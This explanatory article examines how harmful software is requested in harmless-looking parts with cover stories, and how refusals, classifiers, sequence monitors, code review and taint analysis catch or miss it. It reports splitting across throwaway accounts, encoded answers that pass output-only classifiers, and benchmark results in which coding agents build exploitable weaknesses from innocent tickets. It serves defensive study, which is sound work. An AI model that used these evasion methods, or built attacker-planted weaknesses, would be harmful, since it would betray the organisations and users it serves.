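# Harmful Software Built from Harmless-Looking Parts: Splitting, Cover Stories and the Review of AI-Generated Code

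## The problem: harmful programs requested in harmless-looking parts

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write programs on request. Their developers train them to decline requests for malware, which is software made to steal, spy or destroy. Someone who expects a refusal can ask for the program in parts that each look like ordinary programming work, and give an innocent reason for the requests. A dishonest contributor to a shared software project can try to deceive its reviewers in the same way, by submitting a harmful change as several small ones, each with a reassuring description.

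Suppose a small firm uses an office program for letters and appointments. A programmer adds a function (a block of code that does one job) that reads the user's contacts, as any mail-merge feature must. Another function packs data into a file, as backup tools do. A third sends a file to a web address, as programs do when they upload photographs or crash reports. Many legitimate programs contain all three. But if the program runs them in sequence every time it starts, without notifying the user, it sends the user's contacts to whoever controls that web address.

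Whether the three functions steal the user's contacts depends on the order in which the program calls them, who owns the web address, and whether the user knows what is happening. If the user runs them by pressing a button marked "back up my contacts", the same functions make a useful feature.

### Splitting and cover stories

*Splitting*, which the research literature calls decomposition, means dividing a task into parts so that no single part shows the aim of the whole. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give a formal version. Let h be the harmful aim and q₁, …, qₖ the requests. The requests form a decomposition attack if

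q₁ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, while qᵢ ⊭ h for every single i,

where ⊨ stands for "is enough to accomplish". For the address book, k is four: the three functions, plus the few lines that call them in order. A requester who can program a little may well write those lines at home, and then the requests that reach the model fall short of h even taken together. Read strictly, the definition leaves that case out, although it is the case in which the model has least to go on.

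The formula also concerns only what a part can accomplish, so a part could satisfy it and still look suspicious. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026), a collection of test tasks for AI agents, adds a condition about how each part looks. The whole task must be harmful and need several dependent steps, but no step may amount to a harmful instruction on its own. The task must also be too hard for a weak model without safety training. If such a model could write the whole program, an attacker would have no reason to split the task to trick a model with safety training.

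Dividing the steps is often not enough, because a neutral step can become harmful once somebody fills in the details. In an example from Kothamasu and colleagues, inserting rows into a database is routine, but inserting a backdated row into an audit log is tampering. Sending a file to a web address also becomes harmful when the file is somebody else's address book.

Splitting a program therefore usually leaves some sign of its purpose. In the office program, some line of code has to run the upload without showing the user a window or message or asking them anything, and an attentive reader may ask why. A *cover story* is an innocent explanation that someone attaches to a request or to code to address such suspicions, such as a claim to own the accounts in question or to have permission for a security test. Google observed people posing to its Gemini model as cybersecurity researchers, or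 as students in a "capture-the-flag" computer security contest, to get information that the model would otherwise have withheld.

Splitting a harmful program removes evidence of its purpose from each part, and a cover story explains away whatever evidence is left. Splitting also makes the story easier to invent, because it only has to explain why one upload function runs without a visible window ("it is a nightly backup"), rather than excuse a complete data-stealing program. If someone notices that several requests belong together, the story helps again by making them look like parts of a respectable project.

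One real case combined splitting with a cover story. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that attackers, whom it assessed to be a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its coding tool Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the attackers broke the attacks into small tasks that seemed innocent, withheld the full context, and told the model that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing defensive testing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds that the campaign's way of working has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. That statement is about attacks that an AI system carries out largely by itself, and doesn't measure how common splitting has become.

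### Four checks and what reaches each of them

Code that a model writes may meet up to four checks before anyone runs it.

The earliest safeguard is the model's own refusal, which it learns in training. The model normally judges one request along with the conversation before it. A model that refused every request for an upload function would be wrong nearly every time. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, counts it as a fault when a model judges a request harmful based on "superficial features rather than careful consideration". It also acknowledges that Anthropic can see patterns across many interactions that individual conversations may not reveal.

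A *coding agent*, a language model that reads, writes and runs code in a software project with little supervision, is in a slightly better position because it can open the files that earlier requests produced. But if each task starts a fresh session, it has no memory of the conversations in which somebody asked for those files.

Many providers add *classifiers*, separate models that screen requests or answers and block those they judge harmful. Designs differ in how much of an exchange each classifier can read. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an older arrangement at Anthropic in which one classifier read the user's prompt and another read only the answer. An answer written in an agreed code could then pass, because the classifier that read it had no access to the prompt that set up the code. The replacement, an "exchange classifier", judges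 the prompt first and then, while the model is still writing, judges each batch of the answer together with the prompt. This takes more computing, so the company added a lighter first screen that passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. These classifiers guard against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they illustrate how much of an exchange a classifier can read but are not evidence about malware.

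Even a classifier that reads a whole conversation can miss a harmful program if the requester spreads the work over several conversations. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a malware author who signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, and then abandoned the account. OpenAI still found the accounts through abuse detection that it runs at scale. The direct answer to splitting is a *sequence monitor*, which judges each request together with the requests that came before it, but this requires a way to identify which requests belong together. That is even harder when the requests go to different companies, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who misuse AI may turn to different models at different points in an operation.

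Automated code review happens after the code is written and usually examines a *diff*, the list of lines that a change adds to or removes from a program. The reviewer may be another language model or a static analyser, a tool that searches code for known dangerous patterns without running it. In *MOSAIC-Bench*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) test how coding agents handle harmful work that arrives in instalments. They note that the static analyser they used is designed to check one saved change at a time and doesn't consider how several changes combine. They also tested model reviewers, giving them either the diff alone or the entire project after the change. The diff covered all the instalments at once, so even the reviewers given only the diff saw more than they would have if they had reviewed each change as it came in.

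Human review comes last. A colleague reads a *pull request*, which is a proposed change with its diff and a description by its author, and approves it or sends it back. Of the four, the human reviewer has the most freedom to look further, and can search the rest of the project, remember last month's change, or ask questions. But the reviewer is given a single pull request, and forms expectations from the author's description before reading any code.

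In the address book example, there are three or four requests, and as many exchanges, diffs and pull requests, each acceptable on its own. Checks strict enough to stop such parts would also stop the honest programs that contain them. Any comparison of checks therefore needs two figures. The *evasion rate* is the share of changes known to be harmful or vulnerable that a reviewer approves. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless items that a check flags. Pramod and colleagues treat the false-positive rate as a limit, because a company can tolerate stopping or escalating only a small fraction of honest traffic, and they judge a check by how much harm it catches within that limit.

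### Who deceives whom, and where the parts come together

Writers on the subject use "decomposition" for at least three different situations. The most useful way to distinguish them is by who joins the parts, because where the parts are joined determines which checks could examine the whole program.

In one, a requester deceives a model to obtain a tool and joins the parts on a private machine. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) reports on accounts that OpenAI linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups. The model refused direct requests for malicious code, so the account holders mostly asked for building blocks. The outputs included scripts that pack files into an archive and send them off, much like two of the three functions in the office program. OpenAI describes such outputs as "not inherently malicious" unless someone uses them maliciously elsewhere, and says that the user "likely" assembled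 them into malicious workflows. It could not verify what happened outside its own service. The only safeguards in this case are the model's refusal and the classifier. Code review does not apply, because the attacker owns the project and the victims are strangers.

A different kind of attacker writes *tickets*, the short work orders that many firms keep in a shared list to hand out programming work. Some firms now give tickets straight to coding agents. Steinberg and Gal study an attacker who can write to that list, such as a dishonest insider or someone who has taken over a manager's account. This attacker never expresses a harmful wish to anyone. The agent carries out one routine ticket after another, and the parts come together inside the organisation's own code. In their tests, the result is a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker can exploit later, rather than a program that steals.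 To check that no single part does the harm, they run an automatic attack on the running program, which must fail after each of the first two tickets and succeed after the third. The organisation is both the project's owner and the victim, and all four checks can apply. The defender can also read all the code, which isn't possible when a criminal assembles it at home.

In the remaining situation, the code only disguises a question. An attacker breaks a forbidden question, for instance about a chemical weapon, into fragments, scatters them through what looks like a program, and asks the model to reassemble the question and answer it. Cunningham and colleagues call this a *reconstruction attack*. The attacker wants the text of the answer and does not intend to run the program. Because the model joins the parts within a single exchange, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*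 can propose a fairly direct remedy, which is to judge the answer together with the prompt. There is less reason to expect this remedy to work against the criminal with many accounts or the insider with a list of tickets, because the parts of their programs may never appear in the same exchange.

Pramod and colleagues study splitting alongside *prompt injection*, in which a harmful instruction reaches an agent through something it reads, such as an email or a web page. Prompt injection is a separate problem because the user is honest and the deception comes from outside, but some of the same monitors may help with both.

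### Stated context and program context

A reviewer who doubts the upload function in the office program can turn to two kinds of information about it.

*Stated context* is anything the requester or author says about the code that the reviewer has not verified. It includes the explanation in a prompt, the text of a ticket and the description on a pull request. It also includes comments in the code, because the computer ignores them and an author can write anything in them. Names count too, because a function called "nightly_backup" would run the same way under any other name.

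*Program context* is the rest of the code, its data flows (the paths information takes between parts) and its change history, all of which a reviewer can inspect. In the office program, the reviewer could see that the contacts go into the file and the file goes to the web address. They could also check whether any screen asks the user first, whether other parts of the program use the same web address, and whether one author added all three functions in the same two weeks. An attacker can't change any of these facts with a false description, only by changing the program.

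Program context is therefore the better evidence of the code's *function*, in a second sense of the word: what the assembled code does when it runs. Even so, there are theoretical limits on what any inspection can establish. The program text may not show the code's *purpose*, which is what someone will use it for and on whom. An honest backup service and a thief could use identical code, with different people in charge of the server that receives the data. Such code, which serves legitimate and harmful ends without alteration, is *dual-use*. To judge it, a reviewer needs facts from outside the program, such as who controls the server and whether the users agreed. A later procedure for judging code by both function and purpose must account for such facts without simply taking the author's word for them.

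Program context can also be missing altogether. An agent or a reviewer inside the firm can search the project, but a chat model asked only for a file-upload function has no surrounding program to inspect. Almost all the information it can get about how the function will be used comes from the person asking.

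## Why checking each part does not settle what the whole program does

In an example with invented numbers, one software project in 10,000 is harmful. A reviewer is looking at a project with eight parts, each of a kind 1.5 times as likely to occur in a harmful project as in an honest one. How worried should the reviewer be after seeing one part, or all eight?

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of harm after seeing the evidence equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is in a harmful project than in an honest one.

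| What the reviewer knows | Combined ratio | Odds, harmful to honest | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 | 1 to 9,999 | 0.01% |
| One part | 1.5 | 1 to 6,666 | 0.015% |
| All eight parts | 25.6 | 1 to 390 | 0.26% |
| All eight parts and how they connect | 25,600 | 2.6 to 1 | 72% |

The figure for eight parts is 1.5 to the eighth power. It is correct only if the parts are independent, meaning that having one part makes a project no more or less likely to have another, both among harmful projects and among honest ones.

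On these numbers, a single part is very weak evidence. Even a reviewer who checked all eight parts, but not how they fit together, would accuse about 390 honest projects for each harmful one. The probability that a project is harmful rises sharply only when the reviewer also learns that the program connects the parts in a way 1,000 times as likely in harmful projects as in honest ones, such as uploading the user's contacts at every start without notice. On a logarithmic scale, which is the fair way to compare factors that multiply, the connections supply about two thirds of the evidence and each part about 4%.

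The conclusion depends on the assumed ratio of 1,000. The ratio must be about 390 for the connections to raise the probability to one half, and it may be much lower for dual-use code, such as an honest backup service. With a ratio of 2, the probability would be only about 0.5%. It is also doubtful that the parts are independent. If programs that have one of the parts nearly always have the other seven, seeing all eight is little more evidence than seeing one.

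This reasoning is much older than language models. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, suggested that a system could report events that are rare in normal use, because rare events carry a lot of information. He also saw that an attacker who knows the reporting threshold can stay within it. Splitting a program is one way to do that.

### Secure parts that leak when joined

A better check might give certainty about each part instead of a ratio of 1.5. Would that be enough? In general it would not, and the shortest proof is in *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026). Datalog is a language for deriving facts from rules. Take a single rule,

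p₁ and p₂ ⇒ q,

where q is the harm. A system that has only p₁ cannot derive q, and neither can a system that has only p₂. Put the two together and q follows. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves the same thing for AI agents that combine their capabilities, and concedes that the counterexample is intentionally minimal. The conclusion drawn from it is larger: no architecture that validates components one at a time and then combines them has a formal guarantee of safety as a system. The proof establishes that unsafe combinations of safe parts exist. How common they are is a separate matter, on which it has no bearing.

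Researchers in computer security met a subtler form of the problem in the 1980s, while trying to keep secrets inside systems that people with different clearances share. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave the basic definition, *noninterference*. Let w be any sequence of commands that users give to a system, and let w∖G be the same sequence with every command by the group G struck out. G does not interfere with another group G′ if, for every w and every user u in G′,

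output(w, u) = output(w∖G, u).

Deleting everything that G did changes nothing on u's screen. If G holds the secrets, u cannot learn them from the system.

McCullough (1987), in *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property*, extended noninterference to systems that may respond to the same commands in several ways. Generalized noninterference requires that whatever an ordinary user sees be compatible with any input from the secret side. The hook-up problem is whether two systems that each have such a property still have it when connected.

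Parts that are each secure may not be secure together. In *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, McLean (1994) works through McCullough's counterexample with numbers. In the example, two systems each receive secret messages and pass them on. When a "cancel" command arrives, a system holding no secret message reports "nothing to cancel" on its public side half of the time. A system holding a message never does. If each system works so fast that it never holds a message when the command arrives, the report appears half of the time whatever happens on the secret side, so neither system leaks anything on its own.

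Now connect them, so that the secret output of each is the secret input of the other. A secret message goes back and forth, and one system or the other always has it when the command arrives. If chance decides which, the public sees this:

| Public reports of "nothing to cancel" | No secret message | A secret message in circulation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither system | 25% | 50% |
| Only one particular system (each of two cases) | 25% | 25% |
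| Both systems | 25% | 0% |

Anyone who sees both reports knows that no secret message was in circulation. A dishonest program on the secret side can therefore signal to the outside by sending messages or holding them back. McLean puts the capacity of this leak at about 0.17 bits per symbol (his probabilities give 0.16), although each of the two systems had zero capacity on its own.

Joining secure parts can create leaks when there is feedback between them. McLean shows that generalized noninterference is preserved when one system feeds another without feedback, and Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that the same holds for noninterference in general. This limits the analogy with split programs. Code that reads private data, packs it and sends it off runs in one direction, so a chain of such parts would satisfy noninterference if each part did. But an upload function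 exists to send data out, so nobody could certify that it does. The harm in a split program usually arises more simply, when conditions that are harmless separately are met together.

Work on noninterference shows that even when a security property has been proved for each part, it may not hold once the parts are combined. This affects working tools as well as textbook systems. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld found that two systems can each satisfy the condition that tools such as Jif and SPARK Examiner enforce and still be insecure when they run in parallel.

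Some properties do survive when parts are joined. McCullough (1990), in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, describes restrictiveness, a property that limits what a user can infer about secrets. If connected systems each have it, the combined system has it too. *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation* (2025) proves that program safety carries over from modules to the whole if the modules meet agreed conditions at their boundaries. "Safety" here means correct execution, such as a type checker guarantees, and a program that is safe in this sense can still steal data. The theorem does show that a check on a part must guarantee something about what crosses the part's boundary if it is to be useful once the parts are joined.

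### Limits on judging even a complete program

Even if a reviewer has every part and every connection between them, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it is harmful.

Cohen proved this for viruses, programs that copy themselves into other programs. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector clears it. Either verdict would be wrong, because the program does nothing if the detector calls it a virus and infects other programs if the detector clears it, so no perfect detector exists.

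*On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) derives the same result from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Given any program P that infects nothing, one can build a new program that runs P and then infects a file. The new program behaves as a virus exactly when P stops, so a perfect virus detector would solve the halting problem. *Rice's theorem* generalises this to any property of what programs do, rather than how their code is written, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it has such a property.

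The theorem rules out a detector that is right about every program, but not one that is right about nearly all the programs people write. Evans points out that a detector can avoid one kind of error completely if its makers accept more of the other kind. The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. On a real machine, one could in principle run a program until it stopped or repeated an earlier state, but this is impractical because even 16 kilobytes of memory allow 2 to the power of 131,072 states. Containment is a better option, because a system that redirects a suspicious program's changes to temporary copies of files protects the originals without first having to determine whether the program is harmful. Cohen held that a defender can detect any particular virus and that an attacker can evade any particular detector.

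Rice's theorem also does not explain why reviewing single parts fails, because it applies equally to a program that arrives in one piece. Small parts are often easier to analyse than large programs. For example, code that never jumps backwards always finishes.

Even a perfect analysis of a program's behaviour would not settle its purpose. Evans gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements in web pages, which may be malware or an ad blocker that the machine's owner wants. Cohen noticed that a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, counts as a virus under his definition when it compiles a new version of itself.

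### Permitted answers and a forbidden whole

Goguen and Meseguer deliberately left the "aggregation problem" out of their theory. This problem arises when someone infers unauthorised information from information they are authorised to have. It is also central to *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023). The paper uses "censorship" to mean any filter that lets through texts in a permissible set and replaces all others, for instance with a refusal. It gives three arguments against relying on such filters.

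Glukhov and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to the filtering of language models. These models read and write programs, so a filter that blocked exactly the harmful ones would have to decide a property of program behaviour, and by the theorem no algorithm can do this for every program. They grant that the theorem does not strictly apply to texts of limited length and computers with limited memory, and rely instead on the practical difficulty of detecting malware.

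Glukhov and colleagues close that gap with an argument about codes. A harmful text is still harmful in code if its recipient can decode it, and for any harmful text and any innocent text, some reversible code turns the first into the second. A filter that reads only the answer cannot detect whether the user has arranged such a code with the model. If it must block everything the user might be able to decode into something harmful, it must block every answer or none. The proof assumes that the model can apply arbitrary codes and that the filter has no information about which code is in use. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the strict result does not cover a filter that reads prompts and answers together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. The proof also treats every conceivable code as possible, however unlikely. A filter that weighs probabilities, as in the invented case of the eight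 parts, can reasonably let a bread recipe through.

The argument that bears most directly on splitting needs neither undecidability nor codes. Glukhov and colleagues write a forbidden text w as

w = S(e₁, …, eₙ),

where e₁ to eₙ are pieces and S is the structure that joins them. The user requests each piece in a separate conversation and supplies S privately. Even a flawless filter for single texts lets every piece through, because every piece really is permissible, and S never passes through the filter at all. They call this a mosaic prompt, and one of their examples is ransomware, whose individual functions can each be benign. In the extreme case a model that may give only two different answers could still leak any text, if the user treats one answer as 0 and the other as 1 and asks often enough.

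Glukhov and colleagues add that filters which draw on several sources of information would remain vulnerable to mosaic prompts. Their argument is against judging texts one at a time, so it supports this claim only where the filter cannot link the pieces, or where the pieces reveal too little without S. They recommend treating the matter as a security problem, by controlling who has access to what and monitoring users.

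### What the person who splits the task must know

Somebody has to divide the task and join the results, and a person who can do both may need little help from the model. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of the alphabet. Any forbidden text consists of letters, and a model will supply any letter, but the letters are useless to anyone who does not already know what order to put them in. The smaller the pieces, the more of the harm comes from S, which the model did not supply.

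Their follow-up paper turns this into a measurement. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, compare an adversary's confidence in the right answer to a forbidden question before and after a series of permitted exchanges. If p is the probability that the adversary gives to the right answer beforehand and p′ the probability afterwards, the leakage is

p′ × log(p′ / p).

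For someone who only collects letters, p′ equals p and the leakage is zero. The factor p′ gives more weight to knowledge the adversary can act on, so a rise from 10% to 90% counts a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, though both are ninefold.

A provider could limit this leakage by withholding some answers at random, more often when the possible leakage is greater. Glukhov and colleagues argue that any defence that guarantees a limit on leakage also makes the model less useful to honest people, since they ask many of the same questions. The guarantee also holds only if the number of questions is capped, and someone with many accounts can evade the cap.

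The need for knowledge probably provides less protection in programming than in fields where joining the parts is the hard part. For the office program, S is a few lines of code. The 2023 paper acknowledges that a user might learn the structure from the model itself, and in the 2024 paper another language model does the dividing and joining. An insider who plants a weakness through work tickets needs to know more, because they must understand the organisation's code well enough to see where several ordinary changes will interact. The need for knowledge therefore reduces the number of people who can benefit from splitting, but competent programmers still can.

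### Following data from one part to another

If much of the evidence lies in the connections, a defender needs tools that examine them, such as *taint analysis*. The analyst names sources, such as an address book or a password field, and sinks, such as the network. The tool marks data from a source as tainted, then extends the mark to any variable that receives tainted data and any result computed from it. When tainted data reaches a sink, the tool reports the path. In the office program, that path would run from the contacts through the packed file to the upload.

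The method belongs to a family of information-flow models from the 1970s. Lecture slides from the University of Oregon describe these models as tracking information instead of permissions. Each variable has a security label, and information may pass from x to y only if y's label is at least as high as x's. Information can pass even when the program doesn't copy anything. If a program sets y to 1 when x is zero and to 0 otherwise, anyone who reads y learns whether x is zero.

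A tool that follows only copies will miss such flows, while one that follows every possible influence raises false alarms. Goguen and Meseguer complained in 1982 that chaining together everything that "potentially flows" leaves analysts with many cases that cannot occur. In practice, Rice's theorem means that the makers of the tool must choose which errors to accept.

Taint analysis can also work one function at a time, provided that it records a summary of each function, such as "returns private data" or "sends its first argument to the network", rather than a verdict. Neither summary shows harm by itself, but together with the line of code that passes the first function's result to the second, they show that private data reaches the network. A reviewer who had recorded only that each function was harmless would have to re-examine both when that line was added. The modules with agreed boundary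 conditions rest on the same principle, because the results of separate checks can be combined later only if they describe what goes into and comes out of each part.

The method fails when the tool cannot follow the data, such as when one program writes it to a database and an unrelated program reads it, or when the requester joins the parts on a private machine. It also reports the legitimate backup feature along with the theft, because the data takes the same path in both. Some weaknesses are omissions, such as a permission check that one change leaves out, and these may leave no tainted path to report. Steinberg and Gal tested how a real static analyser handles weaknesses introduced a piece at a time.

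## Experiments in which coding models build the parts

An early experiment, in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024), paired a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weaker one that usually complies but programs badly. The main coding task was to produce a working program with a chosen weakness, which somebody could slip into a shared project and exploit later. The capable model, which was not told about the weakness, wrote a program without it. The weaker model then added it.

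The pair that gained most, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B, succeeded in 43% of 300 tasks. Alone, Llama succeeded in about 3% and Opus in none. In a second test, on scripts for attacking computers, the more capable model only solved harmless problems related to the task, and the weaker one used the solutions as examples. The best pair succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 11% for the best single model.

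Dividing the work into steps was not enough to produce these gains. When each weak model did both steps itself, Llama stayed at about 3% and Mistral 7B fell from 24% to 17%. The improvement came from the capable model's work on harmless requests, so stricter refusals would not have helped. A developer who tests each model separately will underestimate what a person with access to both can do.

The exact rates are less reliable than the gap between them, because one language model wrote the tasks and another, GPT-4, judged whether the code worked and contained the weakness. The gains also varied widely. Mistral 7B doubled its rate to 50% with help from Opus, while the similar Mixtral 8x7B rose only from 25% to 31%.

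### Splitting within one conversation

A single model can also receive all the parts. *MOCHA* (Wahed, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) of about 10,000 harmful coding prompts in 13 categories of threat, including ransomware, spyware and keyloggers, which record what a victim types. About two thirds are single requests. In the rest, a language model has split the harmful task across a conversation of up to five requests.

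Each request in a conversation has a label for how suspicious the conversation has become by that point: benign, slightly suspicious, highly suspicious or malicious. A request that would look ordinary by itself can therefore count as malicious because of what came before it. Wahed and colleagues want a model to help while the conversation is innocent and to stop once the aim is clear.

Few of the 19 models tested did this reliably. The average rejection rate ranged from 13.0% to 54.5% among closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and from 2.5% to 49.0% among open models, which anyone can download. Every model rejected a smaller share of conversations than of single requests. The drop was 45 percentage points for GPT-4o, 54 for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, and about 6 for some models that rejected few requests to begin with.

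It is hard to say how much of the drop comes from splitting, because each request in a conversation also uses a tactic from a list of known ways to get round refusals. In the published example, these tactics are cover stories. The last request in that example is labelled "malicious" and asks the model to combine everything. A model that complies at that point has the whole sequence, including the information about how the parts connect, so its failure is different from that of a filter that checks one part at a time.

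GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 date from 2024, so their rejection rates are a poor guide to current systems. The training result may stay relevant for longer. Wahed and colleagues further trained (fine-tuned) nine open models on examples from MOCHA, which raised their average rejection rate from 22% to 48%. The strongest, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, went from 49% to 80%, whereas adding a safety instruction to its prompt raised its rate only to 56%. Fine-tuning also raised its rejection rate for logic bombs, programs that do damage when some condition is met, from 38% to 71%, although the training examples contained none.

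The model's score on ordinary programming exercises fell only slightly, from 80.1% to 79.3%. This suggests that it kept its programming skill, but it does not measure the false-positive rate, because short exercises do not resemble the upload and backup functions that honest developers ask for. The rejection rates are also limited, because Wahed and colleagues did not run the code that the models produced and wrote all the requests in advance, while a real attacker would adapt to each answer.

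Refusals in chat may also be a poor guide to what a coding agent does. In *Refused in Chat, Written in Code*, Kumar and Maple (2026) found that four models complied with only 8 of 816 harmful requests when asked directly, but with all 816 inside a longer coding workflow.

### Three tickets and one weakness

In these experiments somebody still asks a model for something harmful, if only at the end. In *MOSAIC-Bench*, Steinberg and Gal removed even that request. Their attacker is the dishonest ticket writer, whose tickets ask only for ordinary additions and repairs to a web application. The benchmark has 199 *chains* of three tickets each. Each chain makes one of ten applications vulnerable to attack, but only when all three tickets are done. The vulnerabilities belong to 31 classes in a public catalogue, including some that expose private data and others that let a user act with someone else's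 permissions.

The benchmark's main strength is that it counts an agent's work as exploitable only if an attack succeeds on the running application. Steinberg and Gal repeated 100 successful attacks by hand and confirmed every one. By contrast, MOCHA counts refusals, and Jones and colleagues relied on a model to assess the code.

However, "exploitable" does not always mean that damage follows. In the paper's opening example, the attack lets a user store extra fields of their choosing in their own record. This is dangerous only if another part of the program later trusts those fields. The benchmark counts storing them as a success for this class of weakness, which accounts for 17 of the 199 chains.

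The tickets also have to look ordinary. Five outside programmers read the tickets of the 21 chains that reviewers missed most often, and found nothing suspicious in at least 80% of their judgements. Only the authors themselves checked whether the tickets of the other 178 chains looked ordinary.

Steinberg and Gal gave the chains to nine coding agents from six companies. Each ticket started a fresh session, and only the code from earlier tickets carried over. Claude Opus 4.6 ended with exploitable code in 53% of chains and GPT 5.3 in 86%, with the other seven in between. The agents refused twice in nearly 1,800 attempts, both times on the same chain. Only about one chain in twenty stayed safe with all four agents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

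The lack of refusals is not in itself a fault, since an honest firm might well write the same tickets. An agent can still carry them out safely, and the finished code resisted the attack in 47% of chains with Opus 4.6 and 38% with GPT 5.4. Steinberg and Gal describe splitting as silencing the agents' defences, which is too strong if even part of this resistance was deliberate. In these chains, the agent may have noticed the danger, or it may have written the feature differently and avoided the weakness by luck. Kothamasu and colleagues face a similar ambiguity, since an agent can fail a harmful task because it refuses or because it lacks the skill, and they report what share of the failures came with a refusal.

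### What the direct requests show

For comparison, Steinberg and Gal merged the three tickets of a chain into one request and gave it to four of the agents. Far fewer runs ended in exploitable code: none for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.9% for Opus 4.6, 9.3% for GPT 5.4 and 20.4% for GPT 5.3. The two Claude models refused 78% and 89% of these requests. The GPT models mostly did the work but added protection that removed the weakness.

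Steinberg and Gal present this as a comparison on the same chains, but it appears to have covered only some of them. The percentages correspond to one, five and eleven cases out of 54, and no whole number of cases out of 199 gives any of them. A true rate of around 5% could still produce zero cases in 54 chains. The difference from 53% or more is far too large to be due to chance, but the two sets of figures may not describe the same chains.

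One possible explanation for the contrast is that the agent misses the danger because, in a fresh session, it doesn't know what the previous tickets asked for. Steinberg and Gal tested this by keeping all three tickets in one session. Their figures do not support their conclusion that remembering earlier tickets closes about half of the gap between split and direct requests.

| Agent | Exploitable after three separate tickets | Exploitable after one direct request | Gap, in points | Drop with one shared session, in points | Share of the gap closed |
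|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 | 85.9% | 20.4% | 65.5 | 22.6 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.8% | 0% | 58.8 | 15.4 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.3% | 1.9% | 51.4 | 10.4 | 20% |
| GPT 5.4 | 61.8% | 9.3% | 52.5 | 2.0 | 4% |

On these numbers, memory closes between 4% and 35% of the gap, with a median of about 23%. The Gemini and Kimi agents, for which there is no direct-request figure, hardly changed. The correction strengthens Steinberg and Gal's broader claim that missing memory is not the main reason agents build the weakness. GPT 5.4 had all three tickets in the same conversation and still produced exploitable code in about 60% of chains. A firm that only gives its agents longer memories is unlikely to see much improvement.

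A more serious doubt is whether the direct requests revealed the flaw. According to the paper's appendix, they described the change in technical terms, like an ordinary ticket, and did not ask for a weakness. Yet in one refusal quoted in the paper, Opus 4.6 objects that the request "explicitly asks me to introduce a security vulnerability", and in another an agent says that it has been asked to do so deliberately. The models may have worked this out from the technical description, but it seems more likely that at least some of the direct requests revealed the flaw.

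If so, the experiment changed two things at once. The direct requests were whole and probably disclosed the flaw, while the tickets were split and did not disclose it. A fairer test would include the complete change in a single ticket, written in the same innocent style as the three. If agents built the weakness from that ticket about as often as from the three, the effect would come from hiding the flaw rather than from splitting the request. If they built it much less often, that would show that splitting makes agents more likely to build it.

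Other evidence suggests that secrecy could explain a lot. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested coding agents on ordinary requests for new features in existing projects, with no attacker and no splitting. One set of tests checked whether each feature worked, and another checked whether it was secure. The agent that did best on function produced a working feature in 57% of tasks, but its code was both working and secure in only 11.8%. In roughly 45% of all tasks, its code worked but was insecure.

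The two benchmarks use different tasks, so the 45% figure cannot replace the missing condition. It does mean that a high rate of exploitable code after innocent tickets does not necessarily show that splitting defeated a safeguard, because the agents may just be poor at noticing security problems that nobody mentions. Zhao and colleagues also tried naming the kind of weakness to avoid, and secure results rose by only about three points. This makes it more likely that the direct requests in MOSAIC-Bench pointed to the particular flaw, since a general hint is unlikely to have produced so much protected code.

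Steinberg and Gal kept 199 of about 400 candidate chains. Of the rejected chains, about 45% failed because the attack worked only some of the time, and another quarter because the division into tickets looked forced. Because of this selection, they warn that their rates do not apply to tickets in general. A real attacker would also select chains, and could practise on a copy of the application, so the rates are more informative about a patient insider than about a careless one. Several language models helped design the chains, and three of them were later among the nine agents tested. On average, those three built the weakness less often than the others did, which gives no sign that helping with the design affected the results.

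### Reviewing the finished change

Even if the agent builds the weakness, a reviewer can still reject it. Steinberg and Gal gave ten language models the combined diff for all three tickets and told them to act as a senior engineer doing a normal review. On average, the models approved 24.8% of the exploitable changes. With access to all the project's files as they stood after the change, they approved 16.4%.

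These rates cannot simply be combined with the agents' rates. The reviewers seem to have judged a reference version of each chain, since the percentages are fractions of 199 and no agent produced 199 exploitable results. Multiplying the agents' median of 65% by 24.8% would give about 16% of chains getting through both stages, but only if the chains that agents readily complete are as hard to review as the rest.

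Four of the ten models also reviewed the diff with a different instruction, as did a much smaller model, Google's Gemma-4-E4B. This instruction described the reviewer as a *pentester*, someone whose job is to break into systems to find their weaknesses.

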